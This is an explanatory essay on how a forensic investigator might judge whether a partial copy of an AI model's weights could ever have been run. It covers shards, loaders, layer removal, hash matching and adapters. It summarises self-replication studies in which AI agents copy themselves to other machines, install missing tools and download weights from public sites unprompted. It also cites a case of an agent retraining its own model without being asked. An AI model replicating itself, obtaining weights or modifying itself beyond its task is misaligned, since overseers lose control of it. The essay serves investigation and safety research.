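# Arguments that a copied AI model could never have been run, and where they fail

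## What does a copied model need in order to run, and what does "could never have been run" assert?

A trained AI model is stored as ordinary files, which anyone with access can copy. Copies can turn up after a theft or a leak, and researchers now also test whether an AI system can copy itself to another machine without human help. An investigator who finds a copy has to report whether it ever produced a working model. Some copies appear unable to produce a running model as found, because files are missing or the machine has no suitable hardware. An investigator might conclude that such an inert-looking copy could never have been run. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what a model needs in order to run and on how much "never" covers.

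### What the files are

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Engineers also call them parameters and give a model's size by their count. A model of 60 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, apiece fills 120 GB. The saved files of a model make up its checkpoint: the weights, usually with a configuration file and a tokenizer. (In Hugging Face's *Loading models*, part of the documentation of the widely used Transformers library, "checkpoint" means the weights alone. An investigator needs the wider sense, since the small files matter too.)

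Software that saves a large checkpoint normally splits the weights into several files, called shards. Transformers does so by default above 50 GB, and the user can set a smaller maximum. It also writes a small index file that lists which shard holds each block of weights. In Hugging Face's example, a model of about 29 GB is split into six shards, with the table that turns input into numbers in shard 1 and the output layer in shard 6. A missing shard therefore removes only the blocks it held.

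The configuration file records settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A program can use it, along with code that defines the layers, to build the model's structure, but that structure holds random numbers and produces meaningless output until someone loads the weights. The tokenizer converts text into the numbered units that the model accepts and converts the model's numerical output back into text. The configuration file and the tokenizer are both tiny compared with the weights.

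### From files to answers

Running the model from these files requires an inference engine, which is software that loads the weights into memory and computes the model's outputs. It also requires one or more machines with enough memory, and a person or program to start the process.

Quick judgements about whether a model can run most often go wrong over memory. The plain way to load a model is to create it with random weights, then read the trained weights from disk and swap them in. That needs room for two copies, or 240 GB for a 120 GB checkpoint. The Transformers library can now create the model without weights first, which reduces peak memory to roughly the size of the model. It then fills the fastest device, usually a GPU (the kind of processor on which most large models run), and puts what does not fit into ordinary memory, then onto disk. A user can also have it keep the whole model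 on disk and read the weights back at every pass. Hugging Face warns that this is slow, but it works, so the lack of a GPU does not on its own stop a model from running.

The number format also affects how much memory a model needs. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model of 60 billion parameters shrinks from 120 GB to 30 GB. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could set up running copies of themselves on a second machine, which had a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. One of their most successful systems used a model of 123 billion parameters, which would need about 246 GB at 16 bits. The name of its start-up script contains "gptq", a method for compressing weights, which presumably explains how the model fitted. A compressed model computes slightly different outputs and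 is a replica (a running instance with the same weights as the original) only in a looser sense. An investigator should decide beforehand whether to count it.

Between a duplicate on a disk and a model in use lie four stages:

1. **Copying.** The files arrive on a disk.
2. **Loading.** An inference engine reads the weights into memory.
3. **Starting the server.** A process begins to listen for requests, usually on a network port.
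4. **Answering.** The model returns output to a request.

Many server programs load the weights as they start, and a server can be listening while every request to it fails. A model can also run without a server, since someone can load the weights in a short script and read the output on the screen. Showing that no server ever started therefore does not rule out that the model was loaded, or even that it produced answers.

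Pan and colleagues' experiment follows much the same sequence. The AI system had to gain access to the target machine, transfer its code and weights, install the software, start the model as a service, and then start the agent program, which passes tasks to the model and carries out the commands it writes. A trial counted as a success only if the model and the agent program were both running on the target and the agent replied when a tester greeted it. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. A system could transfer all its files and still fail the trial, but the researchers also scored partial progress.

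The researchers set a time limit of two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones, based mainly on how long the files took to transfer. The "machines" were containers, isolated environments on one physical server, so a transfer over the internet could take much longer. Even so, the later stages took hours at most. The researchers had also left some necessary packages off the software list on purpose, and in a further test of one system they removed the basic computing framework or the package installer from the target. That system installed what was missing. If an investigator finds no inference engine on a disk, one may still have been installed and removed before the examination.

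### When a copy counts as replication

Research on self-replication offers a standard for what a copy must achieve, although researchers don't all define the term the same way. Pan and colleagues define it as an AI system autonomously creating a "running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it can access. Copy-and-paste alone does not meet their definition, because the replica must run as a service and handle instructions. "Separated" means that the replica keeps running if the original shuts down. They therefore excluded models available only through a company's remote interface, because a copied agent would still depend on the uncopied model and would stop when the company switched off its server.

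*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires a "complete, functional replica", which the agent deploys by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines or clusters without human supervision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats this definition almost word for word.

Both definitions require something that runs and works, so a directory of copied files is not yet a replica. They differ on where the weights must be. If a second machine runs the model by reading the weights from storage elsewhere, Pan and colleagues' wording seems to count this as replication, provided the arrangement outlives the original system. Zhang and colleagues' wording fits this case badly, because the weights never moved onto the new machine. An investigator who wants to know whether a replica ran should not decide by where the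 weights are. The word "autonomously" should not decide it either, because a replica that a thief starts by hand is also a running model.

Zhang and colleagues do not always keep to their own definition. They tested 21 models as agents on a computing cluster. Replicating an open model meant copying its weights, but replicating a proprietary one meant copying only the agent program and its configuration, while the model kept running behind its company's interface. They report that Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in 100% of trials, but no weights moved in those trials. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on OpenClaw-type agents, goes further and describes replication as copying the small set of text files that defines the agent, roughly 50 KB. An investigator looking for that kind of replication would be searching for something about two million times smaller than 100 GB of weights.

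"Self-replication" is also used for copying that leaves nothing running. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) begin *SOCK*, a self-replication benchmark, by asking for a functioning and running copy. Yet the lowest level on their scale is a plain file copy within one directory, and they state that copying a local file constitutes self-replication. The hardest replication task in their suite requires the agent to place its code in a neighbouring container and report the location, so a system can pass without anyone starting the copy.

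Other researchers separate these steps. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, breaks autonomous replication into component abilities, with getting the weights out separate from replicating onto computing hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) also treats getting the model to compute as its own step, whether the weights travel with the program or are downloaded from a public site. Because usage varies so much, a report that a model "replicated", or did not, is of little use unless it specifies the stage reached.

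### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an investigator finds part of a model's checkpoint on a storage server with no GPU. The model has 60 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the complete checkpoint is 120 GB, split into 24 shards of 5 GB. The server has 21 of the shards (105 GB), the configuration file and the tokenizer. Each shard's file name includes the total number of shards, as is usual, so the investigator knows that three are missing. The missing shards total 15 GB, or about 7.5 billion weights, an eighth of the model.

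Nine days after the model was copied, the investigator took an image of the disk, an exact duplicate of its contents. The report concludes that the copy could never have been run, because the checkpoint is incomplete and the machine has no GPU.

In one variant of the invented case, the files belong to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. In the other, they belong to a private model that its developer has never released.

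### Three claims in one sentence

The missing GPU is a weak ground for saying the copy could never have been run, for the reasons given above, and the missing shards are a better one. How loading software treats missing shards is a separate question, but even if no inference engine would accept the 21 shards as they stand, it would still be unclear what the investigator had established, because "the copy could never have been run" can mean at least three different things.

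| Claim | Machines covered | Time covered | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could load these files as found | The storage server | The moment of the image | An inference engine that loads the 21 shards |
| Nobody ever loaded this copy | Every machine that the files reached or that could read them | All nine days | One load of these files, anywhere, with or without additions |
| No replica of this model ran at all | Every machine on which a replica could have run | All nine days | A running instance with the same weights, whatever their source |

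A disk image can directly support only the claim about the files. An investigator can test that claim by trying to run the same 21 shards in an inference engine.

The claim about the copy is broader. It covers every machine that had access to the files during the 216 hours, whereas an image shows one machine at one moment. Several sequences of events could have produced the directory listing that the investigator saw on day nine. The copying may have stopped after 21 shards, and nothing has happened since. Or all 24 may have arrived, after which a second machine with GPUs read them over the network on day two and an administrator short of space deleted three on day six. Or the 21 shards may have been sent on to another machine that already had the other three. The three missing shards alone don't show which of these happened, though timestamps and remnants of deleted files may help.

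The claim about the model is wider still, because it covers any copy of the weights, including copies from other sources. Someone who ran the same weights from another source ran a replica, even if the 21 shards stayed untouched. Readers of a report usually care about this claim, because they want to know whether anyone had, or still has, a working copy of the model. The storage server provides less evidence for this claim than for the others.

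Each successive claim widens what an investigator would have to search, but it does not necessarily imply the claim before it. For example, someone could load the copy and never get a sensible answer out of it. This would refute the claim about the copy but not the claim about the model.

The word "could" makes the investigator's sentence even harder to establish, because "it could never have been run" concerns what anyone was able to do, not just whether anyone loaded the copy. The sentence makes an impossibility claim, that no route to a running replica was open at any time in the period examined. A route is any way a replica could have run even though the copy looks inert. A weaker improbability claim would be that a route was open but probably nobody took it. The two claims require different evidence, and showing that a single route was open refutes only the impossibility claim.

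A search can support a finding of "never" only for the records it covered. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026, in an inquiry unrelated to copied models. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its model Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it described three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The three reported incidents were real, but a statement in July that there had been no others would have been false, however carefully the staff had read the first 141,000 transcripts.

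In the invented case, the meaning of the widest claim, "no replica of this model ran at all", depends on whether the model is open-weight or private. If it is open-weight, the claim is almost certainly false before anyone looks at the server, since strangers all over the world may be running the same weights. The investigator has to narrow it to replicas run by whoever made the copy, or on machines within the inquiry. If the model is private, the claim needs little change beyond excluding the developer's own authorised instances. The directory listing can look the same in both variants, so the investigator has to find out elsewhere who else held the three missing shards during those nine days.

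## Can an incomplete copy be completed later, or run as it is?

The server in the invented case holds seven-eighths of the model's weights. An inference engine loading those files may stop with an error, download the rest automatically, or run with random numbers in place of the missing weights. The outcome depends on which file is missing and how someone started the load.

### How an engine finds the weights

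To load a model, the engine first uses the configuration file to build the model's structure, in which every block of weights has a name. For instance, `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` is a block in the first layer. The engine then looks up each name in the index file, opens the shards, copies each block into its place, and compares the names in the structure with those in the files.

*Instantiate a big model*, an older Hugging Face guide to the Transformers library, describes the engine reading shards one after another, while the current guide describes the weights loading in parallel. The default maximum shard size has also risen, from 5 GB in the older guide to 50 GB today. The 24 shards of 5 GB in the invented case therefore suggest that someone saved the checkpoint with an older version or chose a smaller maximum, since today's default would have produced about three files.

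The index also records the total size of the weights. If the index survives, an investigator can compare that figure with the bytes on the disk and list the missing blocks by name. The server in the invented case has no index file, so the investigator must use the shards. Each shard lists its own blocks, and the configuration file gives the number of layers. Any expected block name that is missing from all 21 lists belongs to a missing shard.

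### What happens when a file is missing

Transformers and vLLM, another widely used engine, handle most of these cases in documented ways. Hugging Face lists the settings that control downloads in Transformers, and the code for the library's loading report (Hugging Face, 2025) deals with blocks that no file supplied. The most informative source for vLLM is the code of one of its loaders, which streams weights from a local disk or from object storage (a network service that holds files and delivers them on request).

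| What is missing | How someone starts the load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shards | By the model's name on a download site, with downloads allowed (the default) | The engine fetches the missing files and loads the complete model |
| Shards | By name in Transformers, with `local_files_only` switched on | No download, and loading fails |
| Shards that the index still lists | From a local folder | Normally an error, when the engine tries to open an absent file |
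| Blocks that neither the index nor any shard lists | From a local folder, in Transformers | The model loads with random values in those blocks, and the engine logs a warning |
| No block, but one has the wrong size | Transformers | An error, unless the user sets `ignore_mismatched_sizes`, which puts random values in that block |
| Index file | From a local folder, with vLLM's streaming loader | The loader reads every weight file that it finds in the folder |
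| Configuration file | From a local folder, in vLLM | An error |

Automatic download is the strongest objection to a report that says a copied model could not have been run because shards were missing. A user who gives the software a model's name doesn't need to know that any files are missing. The software checks its cache, a folder of earlier downloads, and according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, it does not download a file again if an up-to-date version is already there. If the cache held 21 of 24 shards, the software would download the other three. vLLM also requires every loader to include a step that downloads the model.

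This works only if the 21 shards are in the cache. If they are in an ordinary folder and the user gives the folder's path, the engine reads what is there and downloads nothing. The investigator can tell which case applies from the directory layout. In the private variant, a name must also point to a repository that holds the model, and the user needs credentials for that repository.

Transformers fills in random values because people often load a trained model with a new, untrained output layer in order to train it for some task. It therefore reports missing blocks and continues loading. It lists them as "newly initialized" and suggests further training. In a forum thread, *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, a user of version 5.3.0 describes a script that gave sensible output after a similar report, although that checkpoint had surplus blocks, not missing ones.

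The same 21 shards can therefore load or fail to load, depending on the index. With the original index in the folder, the engine would look for a missing shard, such as shard 22, and fail. PyTorch's fine-tuning library likewise raises an error if a checkpoint file "is not found or cannot be loaded". But an index is a short text file that anyone can rebuild from the lists inside the shards. A rebuilt index would not list the missing blocks, and Transformers would then fill those blocks with random numbers and finish loading. That would refute a claim that nobody could load the files, though the model's output might well be gibberish.

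What vLLM does without an index is less clear from users' reports. In the thread *Mistral-small-3.2*, the log records the missing index as information, not as an error. A reply there calls the file necessary, but it appears to come from the forum's bot. Another user's log, in *Mistral Small 3.2 finetune errors out*, shows the same message followed by the start of loading, and the later failure had a different cause. But that checkpoint was a single file, so the engine hardly needed an index. The streaming loader's code is better evidence. For a local folder, it collects all files in the right format and raises an error only if there are none. It doesn't check that a file numbered "of 24" is accompanied by the other 23. Whether the model then starts depends on later checks, which differ between loaders and between versions. An investigator should run the test with the version that was in use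 at the time.

A missing configuration file does stop vLLM. *docker image*, another thread on its forum, shows an error message requiring a folder with a recognised configuration file. But anyone can download that file for an open-weight model. For a private model, someone familiar with the design could work out much of the file from the names and shapes of the blocks.

### Fifteen gigabytes in two minutes

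The three missing shards total 15 GB, or 120 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a server, they would arrive in 120 seconds. At a tenth of that speed, they would take 20 minutes. Nine days passed between the copying and the image, which is enough time to transfer the shards unless the connection averaged less than about 155 kilobits per second. Someone could also have brought them in on a USB stick.

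The missing shards are therefore weak evidence about the nine days before the image. If someone deleted them, a replica could even have kept running, because an engine that has read all the weights into memory no longer needs the files.

The numbers of the missing shards can help explain why they are missing. If shards 22, 23 and 24 are missing, an interrupted copy is a natural explanation, since many tools copy files in name order. If shards 3, 11 and 19 are missing, it is more likely that they were deleted or that some parallel transfers failed. In either case, the set could have been complete at some earlier time.

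### Truncated, archived and encrypted files

A shard can also be present but cut short, for example because a transfer broke off. An investigator might count such a file as missing, yet most of its weights may be readable. The reason is the layout of safetensors, the file format that Transformers uses when it is available. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the format's reference documentation, gives this order:

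1. The first 8 bytes contain a number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes are the header. It is plain text and lists each block's name, number format and shape, together with two positions, BEGIN and END.
3. The weights fill the rest of the file. BEGIN and END count from the start of this part.

A block runs from byte 8 + N + BEGIN of the file up to byte 8 + N + END. In the documentation's example, a block with the shape 1 × 16 × 256 contains 4,096 weights at 16 bits each, so its END is 8,192 higher than its BEGIN. If a 5 GB shard breaks off after 3 GB, every block that ends before the break is intact. Those blocks would hold roughly 60% of the shard's weights, and the header identifies them. A standard loading program may reject the whole file because its length does not match the header, but a short script can still read the intact blocks. A file that has lost its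 beginning is harder to use, because the header that identifies the remaining weights is missing and someone would need to get it from another copy.

An archive, such as a ZIP file, is hardly an obstacle, because anyone can unpack it. Encryption is an obstacle only while the key is out of reach of everyone who might have run the model. A disk image that shows an encrypted file on day nine cannot show whether someone decrypted it on day four, ran the model and kept only the encrypted version. Many servers also encrypt their whole disk and unlock it at start-up, so files that are unreadable in an image of the switched-off machine were readable to ordinary programs while it was on. A report that cites encryption as the reason a copy could not run has to establish who held the key throughout the nine days.

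If the server in the invented case also had an encrypted file of 15 GB or more, the three shards might be inside it, so the investigator could not yet call them missing.

### Does the model need all its layers?

Someone could also run the 21 shards without completing them, by leaving out the layers they do not fully contain. This is possible because in most current language models each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the sum on. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, in effect write this as hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + fₙ(hₙ₋₁), where h is the running total and fₙ is what layer n computes. Without layer n, the next layer receives hₙ₋₁, which differs from its usual input but has the same size and form, so the computation can continue. A layer of random numbers in its place would add something arbitrary to the total.

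Removing layers takes little work. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) describes the procedure as deleting them from the loaded model and lowering the number of layers in the configuration. In its tests, Qwen3-14B processed its input 1.56 times as fast with 15 of its 40 layers removed and nothing put in their place. Someone who began with an incomplete checkpoint would also have to renumber the remaining layers.

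Suppose the model in the invented case has 80 equal layers of 1.5 GB each, ignoring the small share of weights outside them. A 5 GB shard then holds three and a third layers. Three missing shards would leave 10 or 11 layers incomplete if the shards are neighbours and 12 if they are separate, because a layer that straddles two shards needs both. That is 12.5% to 15% of the layers.

Researchers have removed much more than that. An early and much-cited example is *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov and colleagues (2024). In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report that in this and other early work, models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification tests after losing 20–25% of their layers. Those tests mostly ask a model to choose among given answers. Shrestha and colleagues also tested models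 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution in several steps.

| Experiment | Model | Layers removed | Test | Intact model | After removal alone | After repair or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | GSM8K | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | GSM8K | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
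| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | Five multiple-choice tests | 72.4% | Not given | 61.2% |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 25% | Five multiple-choice tests | 72.8% | Not given | 66.8% |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | Five multiple-choice tests | 72.8% | Not given | 59.8% |

Guessing would score about 35% on the five multiple-choice tests, so the 27-billion-parameter model kept most of its ability with 24 of its 64 layers removed. Performance on multi-step mathematics fell much further, partly because the reduced models lose basic arithmetic. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, a reduced model set out a word problem correctly but then gave 32 × 6 as 364. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, summarising held up much better. A reduced model may therefore be useless for mathematics or programming but still write passable prose.

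These researchers chose which layers to remove, whereas an interrupted copy loses whatever was in the missing files. How well a reduced model works depends heavily on which layers are missing. Su and colleagues tested about 53,000 reduced models and found that each original model had a few critical pairs of layers, usually the first ones. Removing one such pair more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two models missing a quarter of their layers scored 24–28%, about the level of guessing, when the missing layers included certain middle ones. They still scored 67.1% and 68.4% when the missing layers were a block of deep ones.

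In the invented case, losing shard 1 would probably make the model unusable as it stands, because that shard would normally hold the first layers and the table that turns input into numbers. Losing three of the later shards might do much less harm. It is unclear whether adjacent gaps are worse than scattered ones at this scale. Su and colleagues found that removing a single block of adjacent layers was a poor choice when they removed about a fifth of the layers or more without repair. But when they removed 15% of the layers in Qwen3-14B, removing the best single block was the best choice overall.

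The repairs in the table also required the intact model. Su and colleagues replaced the missing layers with a simple linear map fitted to values the complete model produced on sample text. Shrestha and colleagues retrained their reduced models on answers written by the complete one. Someone with only 21 shards could do neither. They could retrain on public data, but that worked less well. The reduced Llama model kept 91.4% of its classification performance when retrained on the complete model's answers, and 25.9 percentage points less with the public dataset alone. *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (2026) presents a way to choose which layers to remove without running the original model. With 25% of its layers removed this way, Llama-3.1-8B was close in accuracy to a version pruned by a method that does run the original. But the new method compares the layers' weights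 with one another, so it still needs those weights.

These models all had fewer than 60 billion parameters, and the results vary too much between models to predict what a particular set of 21 shards would do. The investigator can find out by removing the incomplete layers, correcting the configuration and giving the model ordinary tasks. If it answers sensibly, the claim that nobody could use these files is false. That wouldn't disprove the claim that no replica ran, because a model missing an eighth of its weights is a replica only in a looser sense. A reader who wants to know whether someone had a useful model may not care about that distinction, so the report should mention the reduced model either way.

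### Records that could exclude later completion

To show that nobody completed the copy, an investigator has to consider traffic in both directions, to the server and from it.

An investigator can sometimes settle this from the volume of data in the **transfer logs**. If the logs cover all nine days and every network connection, and the server received only a few hundred megabytes after the original copying, the three shards did not arrive over the network. The threshold for ruling this out has to be well below 15 GB, because the same weights occupy only 3.75 GB at 4 bits each. For outgoing traffic, the corresponding figures are 105 GB and about 26 GB. Network logs do not cover a USB stick, so the investigator also needs the operating system's record of connected devices.

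**File-system journals** record recent changes to a disk, and an examiner can often recover the names of created or deleted files from them. If a journal goes back to the original copying and contains no trace of the three shards, that is good evidence that they were never on that disk. But journals have a limited size and overwrite their oldest entries, so the surviving record may begin on day seven and not cover most of the period. Deleted shards may also survive in the disk's free space, where the plain-text header makes a safetensors file fairly easy to recognise, though solid-state disks often clear freed space quickly. A disk that never had room for another 15 GB beside the 21 shards never held all 24 at full precision.

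**Download caches** can give more specific evidence. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a layout that Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and many other programs share. The cache stores each large file under its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Each version of the model has a separate folder of links, which carry the ordinary file names and point to these files. A link for shard 22 that points to nothing suggests that someone removed the shard. The cache also has lock files, which prevent two processes from downloading the same file at once. Their names include the hash, so an investigator who gets the missing shards' hashes from the developer or the download site can search for those hashes on any accessible machine. The machine's environment settings will show whether the cache is somewhere other than its default location. An empty cache rules out only downloads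 through software that uses it.

**An inventory of other holders** has to cover machines that the investigator has never seen. For the private model, the inventory starts with the developer's own storage and backups, the machines that run the model for customers, and everyone with access to any of them. The developer's access logs may show that the account behind the copying read only 21 of the 24 files, which would strongly support an interrupted copy. The inventory also has to go back further than nine days, because someone could have obtained the three missing shards before the other 21 were copied. For the open-weight model, no such inventory is possible, since anyone could have downloaded the missing shards from a public site.

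## Could the weights have come from somewhere other than the copy?

If the model in the invented case is open-weight, whoever made the partial copy could have downloaded the complete checkpoint from a public site instead. At 1 gigabit per second, downloading 120 GB takes 16 minutes, and the files can go straight to a machine with GPUs without touching the storage server. The three missing shards are then almost no evidence about whether a replica ran. The person may have stopped copying after 21 shards because they noticed that downloading was faster, and then run the downloaded model.

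A private model has no public download, but its weights rarely exist in only one place. An investigator therefore has to find out early whether the copied model is private or public. File names and configuration settings are not enough to establish this, because anyone can rename a file or retrain a public model.

### Matching the files to a public model

The reliable test is to compare the files' SHA-256 hashes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The chance that two given files with different contents share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so matching hashes show that the files are identical.

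The investigator can check the copied shards against the public model without downloading it. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* describes a small pointer file that stands in for each large file in a repository and contains the large file's SHA-256 hash. The site also displays the hash on the large file's public page. For example, Zaynes's *testing_lf / model.safetensors* is a 988 MB weight file with a 134-byte pointer. Hugging Face's command-line tool can compare the published hashes with files in its cache or in an ordinary folder. If all 21 shards match, they are the public files, and anyone can download the other three.

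A failure to match proves much less, because the investigator may have guessed the wrong model. Hugging Face has no public service that finds a file from its hash, according to an undated forum reply by Triskel Data Deterministic AI in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, though this may have changed. Without such a service, the investigator has to guess the model from the number of layers and the vocabulary size in the configuration file, then compare hashes with that model's page.

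Files with different hashes can also contain identical weights. If the public repository splits the model into three large shards and someone saves it again as 24 smaller ones, no file will match, though every weight is the same. The investigator can instead compare blocks of weights, using the positions given in the safetensors header. If someone has compressed the weights to 4 bits, the blocks won't match either, and the investigator has to compare the values themselves and allow for rounding.

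A match shows that two sets of weights are the same, but not where either came from. If an investigator finds a replica of an open-weight model on another machine, they can't tell from the weights whether it came from the storage server or the public site. The surrounding files may help, because Hugging Face's download cache names each folder after the repository the files came from. The cache is usually in the user's home directory, so a machine with several accounts may have several caches to search.

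Pointer files can look like a failed copy. Git LFS, an extension of the version-control program Git, stores large files separately from the rest of a project and leaves a pointer in place of each one. GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* shows that a pointer is a few lines of text with a version, a SHA-256 hash and a size. Someone who copies a repository without its large files gets 24 pointers with the same names as the 24 shards, a little over 3 KB in place of 120 GB. The folder contains no weights, but each pointer identifies the exact file to fetch, and Git LFS can fetch it on command if the user has access to the repository. GitHub also sets a maximum file size of 2 to 5 GB, depending on the customer's plan, and Git LFS silently rejects files above 5 GB, so an upload of shards of about that size could be missing a few.

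### An experiment in which some agents downloaded the weights

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for hazardous abilities, has observed AI agents getting model weights from a public source when a complete copy was available. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to gain access to a second machine and install a working model there. In the main set-up, the two machines were containers on one GPU server.

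The first machine held the weights that the agent had to install. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, these were its own. Agents running on Claude or GPT models worked through the provider's interface and couldn't access their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files take up about 119 GB. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests.

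The prompts directed the agents to the weights on the first machine, and in most successful runs the agent copied them across. In a smaller fraction, it downloaded the same model from Hugging Face instead. Air and colleagues report that they neither prompted nor suggested this and saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6.

The study gives no count of such downloads, so an investigator can't use it to estimate how common they are. "Unprompted" also needs some qualification, because the two full prompts printed for the Claude and GPT agents mention that the second machine has internet access. The prompts for the open-weight agents describe an isolated network and do not mention the internet. This difference may partly explain why Opus 4.6 stood out.

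How often this happened hardly matters to an impossibility claim, though. In a download run, an examiner of the first machine would have found a complete set of weights that nobody had copied anywhere, while a replica was answering requests on the second. Air and colleagues define the milestone "obtained weights" as copying them from the first machine to the second, which does not cover the downloads they observed. An investigator using that definition would look for about 119 GB leaving the first machine and find nothing, because the evidence would be on the second machine, which had downloaded the weights from a public site.

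### Small files that a public model completes

An investigator may also find files that cannot run alone but form a working model when combined with a public one. The most common are adapters, small sets of added weights. Developers often specialise a model by training only an adapter and leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

In LoRA, a widely used method, the adapter for a block of weights W consists of two much thinner blocks, B and A. Apart from a scaling factor, the specialised model computes with

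W + BA

in place of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. At a common setting, called rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 262,144 weights, which is 1/256 of the number in W. In the same proportion, an adapter for the invented 60-billion-parameter model would take up about 470 MB, against 120 GB for the model itself.

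An adapter folder normally includes a small configuration file that names the base model, and loading software can use that name to download the base model. If the base model is public, the adapter is the only part anyone needed to copy. Someone who found only the 470 MB adapter might overlook this and report that nobody could run a 60-billion-parameter model from it.

Difference files work in a similar way but can be as large as a whole model. One example is Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers made in 2023 by further training Meta's LLaMA model. Meta's licence did not let them pass on LLaMA's weights, so they published the differences, which were Vicuna's weights minus the corresponding LLaMA weights. Anyone who had LLaMA could add its weights to the differences and recover Vicuna. The version with 13 billion parameters needed 13 billion differences, or 26 GB at 16 bits each.

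A full-size difference file has the same block names and shapes as a normal checkpoint, so an inference engine may load it without an error and then produce gibberish. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the copy is corrupt. A better test is to add the file's numbers to those of each likely base model with the same shapes and check whether any of the resulting models gives sensible answers.

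A difference file can be smaller than an adapter if someone changed only a few weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a blog post by researchers at MIT, who had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same share of the invented model's 60 billion weights would be 9.6 million. With eight bytes for each position and two for each new value, the difference file would be 96 MB. This is one newspaper's account of one edit to a small model, so it is weak evidence about how such an edit would affect the larger one. It does show that a file's size is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behaviour.

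Many private models began as public ones that a company trained further. If that is true of the private model in the invented case, someone could have replaced the three missing shards with the corresponding shards of the public original. Further training often changes individual weights only slightly, so the combination would probably answer sensibly. It would be a replica only in a looser sense, since an eighth of its weights would come from the older model. The investigator can test this by assembling the same combination, and should ask the developer early what the model was trained from.

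### Agents that use a provider's interface

Some AI agents need no weights on their own machine because their model runs elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues replicated closed-model agents of this kind by copying only software and configuration. They gave each of these agents 8 processor cores, 32 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU, whereas each agent that ran on an open-weight model got 16 cores and four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. An image of a closed-model agent's machine would show no weights and no hardware suited to running a large model, yet the agent would work.

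*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Copying only the scaffold replicates the agent but not the model. The copy becomes another user of the provider's service, and nobody outside the provider gains the weights.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the copies should still be counted. In their view, 20 agents that call an outside model pose a risk to a computing cluster comparable to that of 20 agents with local weights, because they still compete for the cluster's resources, add to what its staff must monitor and may escape supervision. That is a reasonable way to assess the danger to a cluster. But an investigator who has to say whether someone obtained a working copy of the weights needs a different count, since all 20 agents that call the outside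 model stop working if the provider closes the account. The provider also holds the relevant records, in request logs that can show when each account used the model and from which network address.

In Palisade's experiment, one of the printed prompts told the Claude and GPT agents to copy their own agent program to the second machine and adjust it to use the local model. A fully successful run with Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore leave Claude's agent program running on Qwen's weights. The result would be a replica of Qwen, not Claude, even though Claude made it.

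The agent can also stay in place while its weights change. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a coding agent that ran on the same open-weight checkpoint as the application it was maintaining. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language and at first got none of the test queries right. Irregular asked the agent to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent retrained the shared model and put the new version into service, so later instances of the agent ran on different weights. Not all agents did this, and they proposed the update more reliably than they completed it. An investigator therefore can't infer which weights an agent uses from its identity. If the hashes on a second machine do not match the original, someone, or the agent itself, may have retrained a replica after it started.

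Many companies sell access to open-weight models by the request, so someone with the 21 shards could have used the same model through such a service without loading any of them. The hosting company's instance is a replica, but it does not refute a claim limited to replicas run by whoever made the copy. The investigator should mention any use of a hosted service separately, since a reader may care more about what the person did with the model than about who owned the server.

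### Other places that may hold a private model's weights

If the model is private and has no public relative, the remaining sources are places that received the weights from the developer, directly or through someone else, and each has its own kind of record.

| Source | Records to examine | What those records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's other stores, such as training checkpoints and compressed versions | Logs of which account read which files, and when | Reads from before the developer switched logging on |
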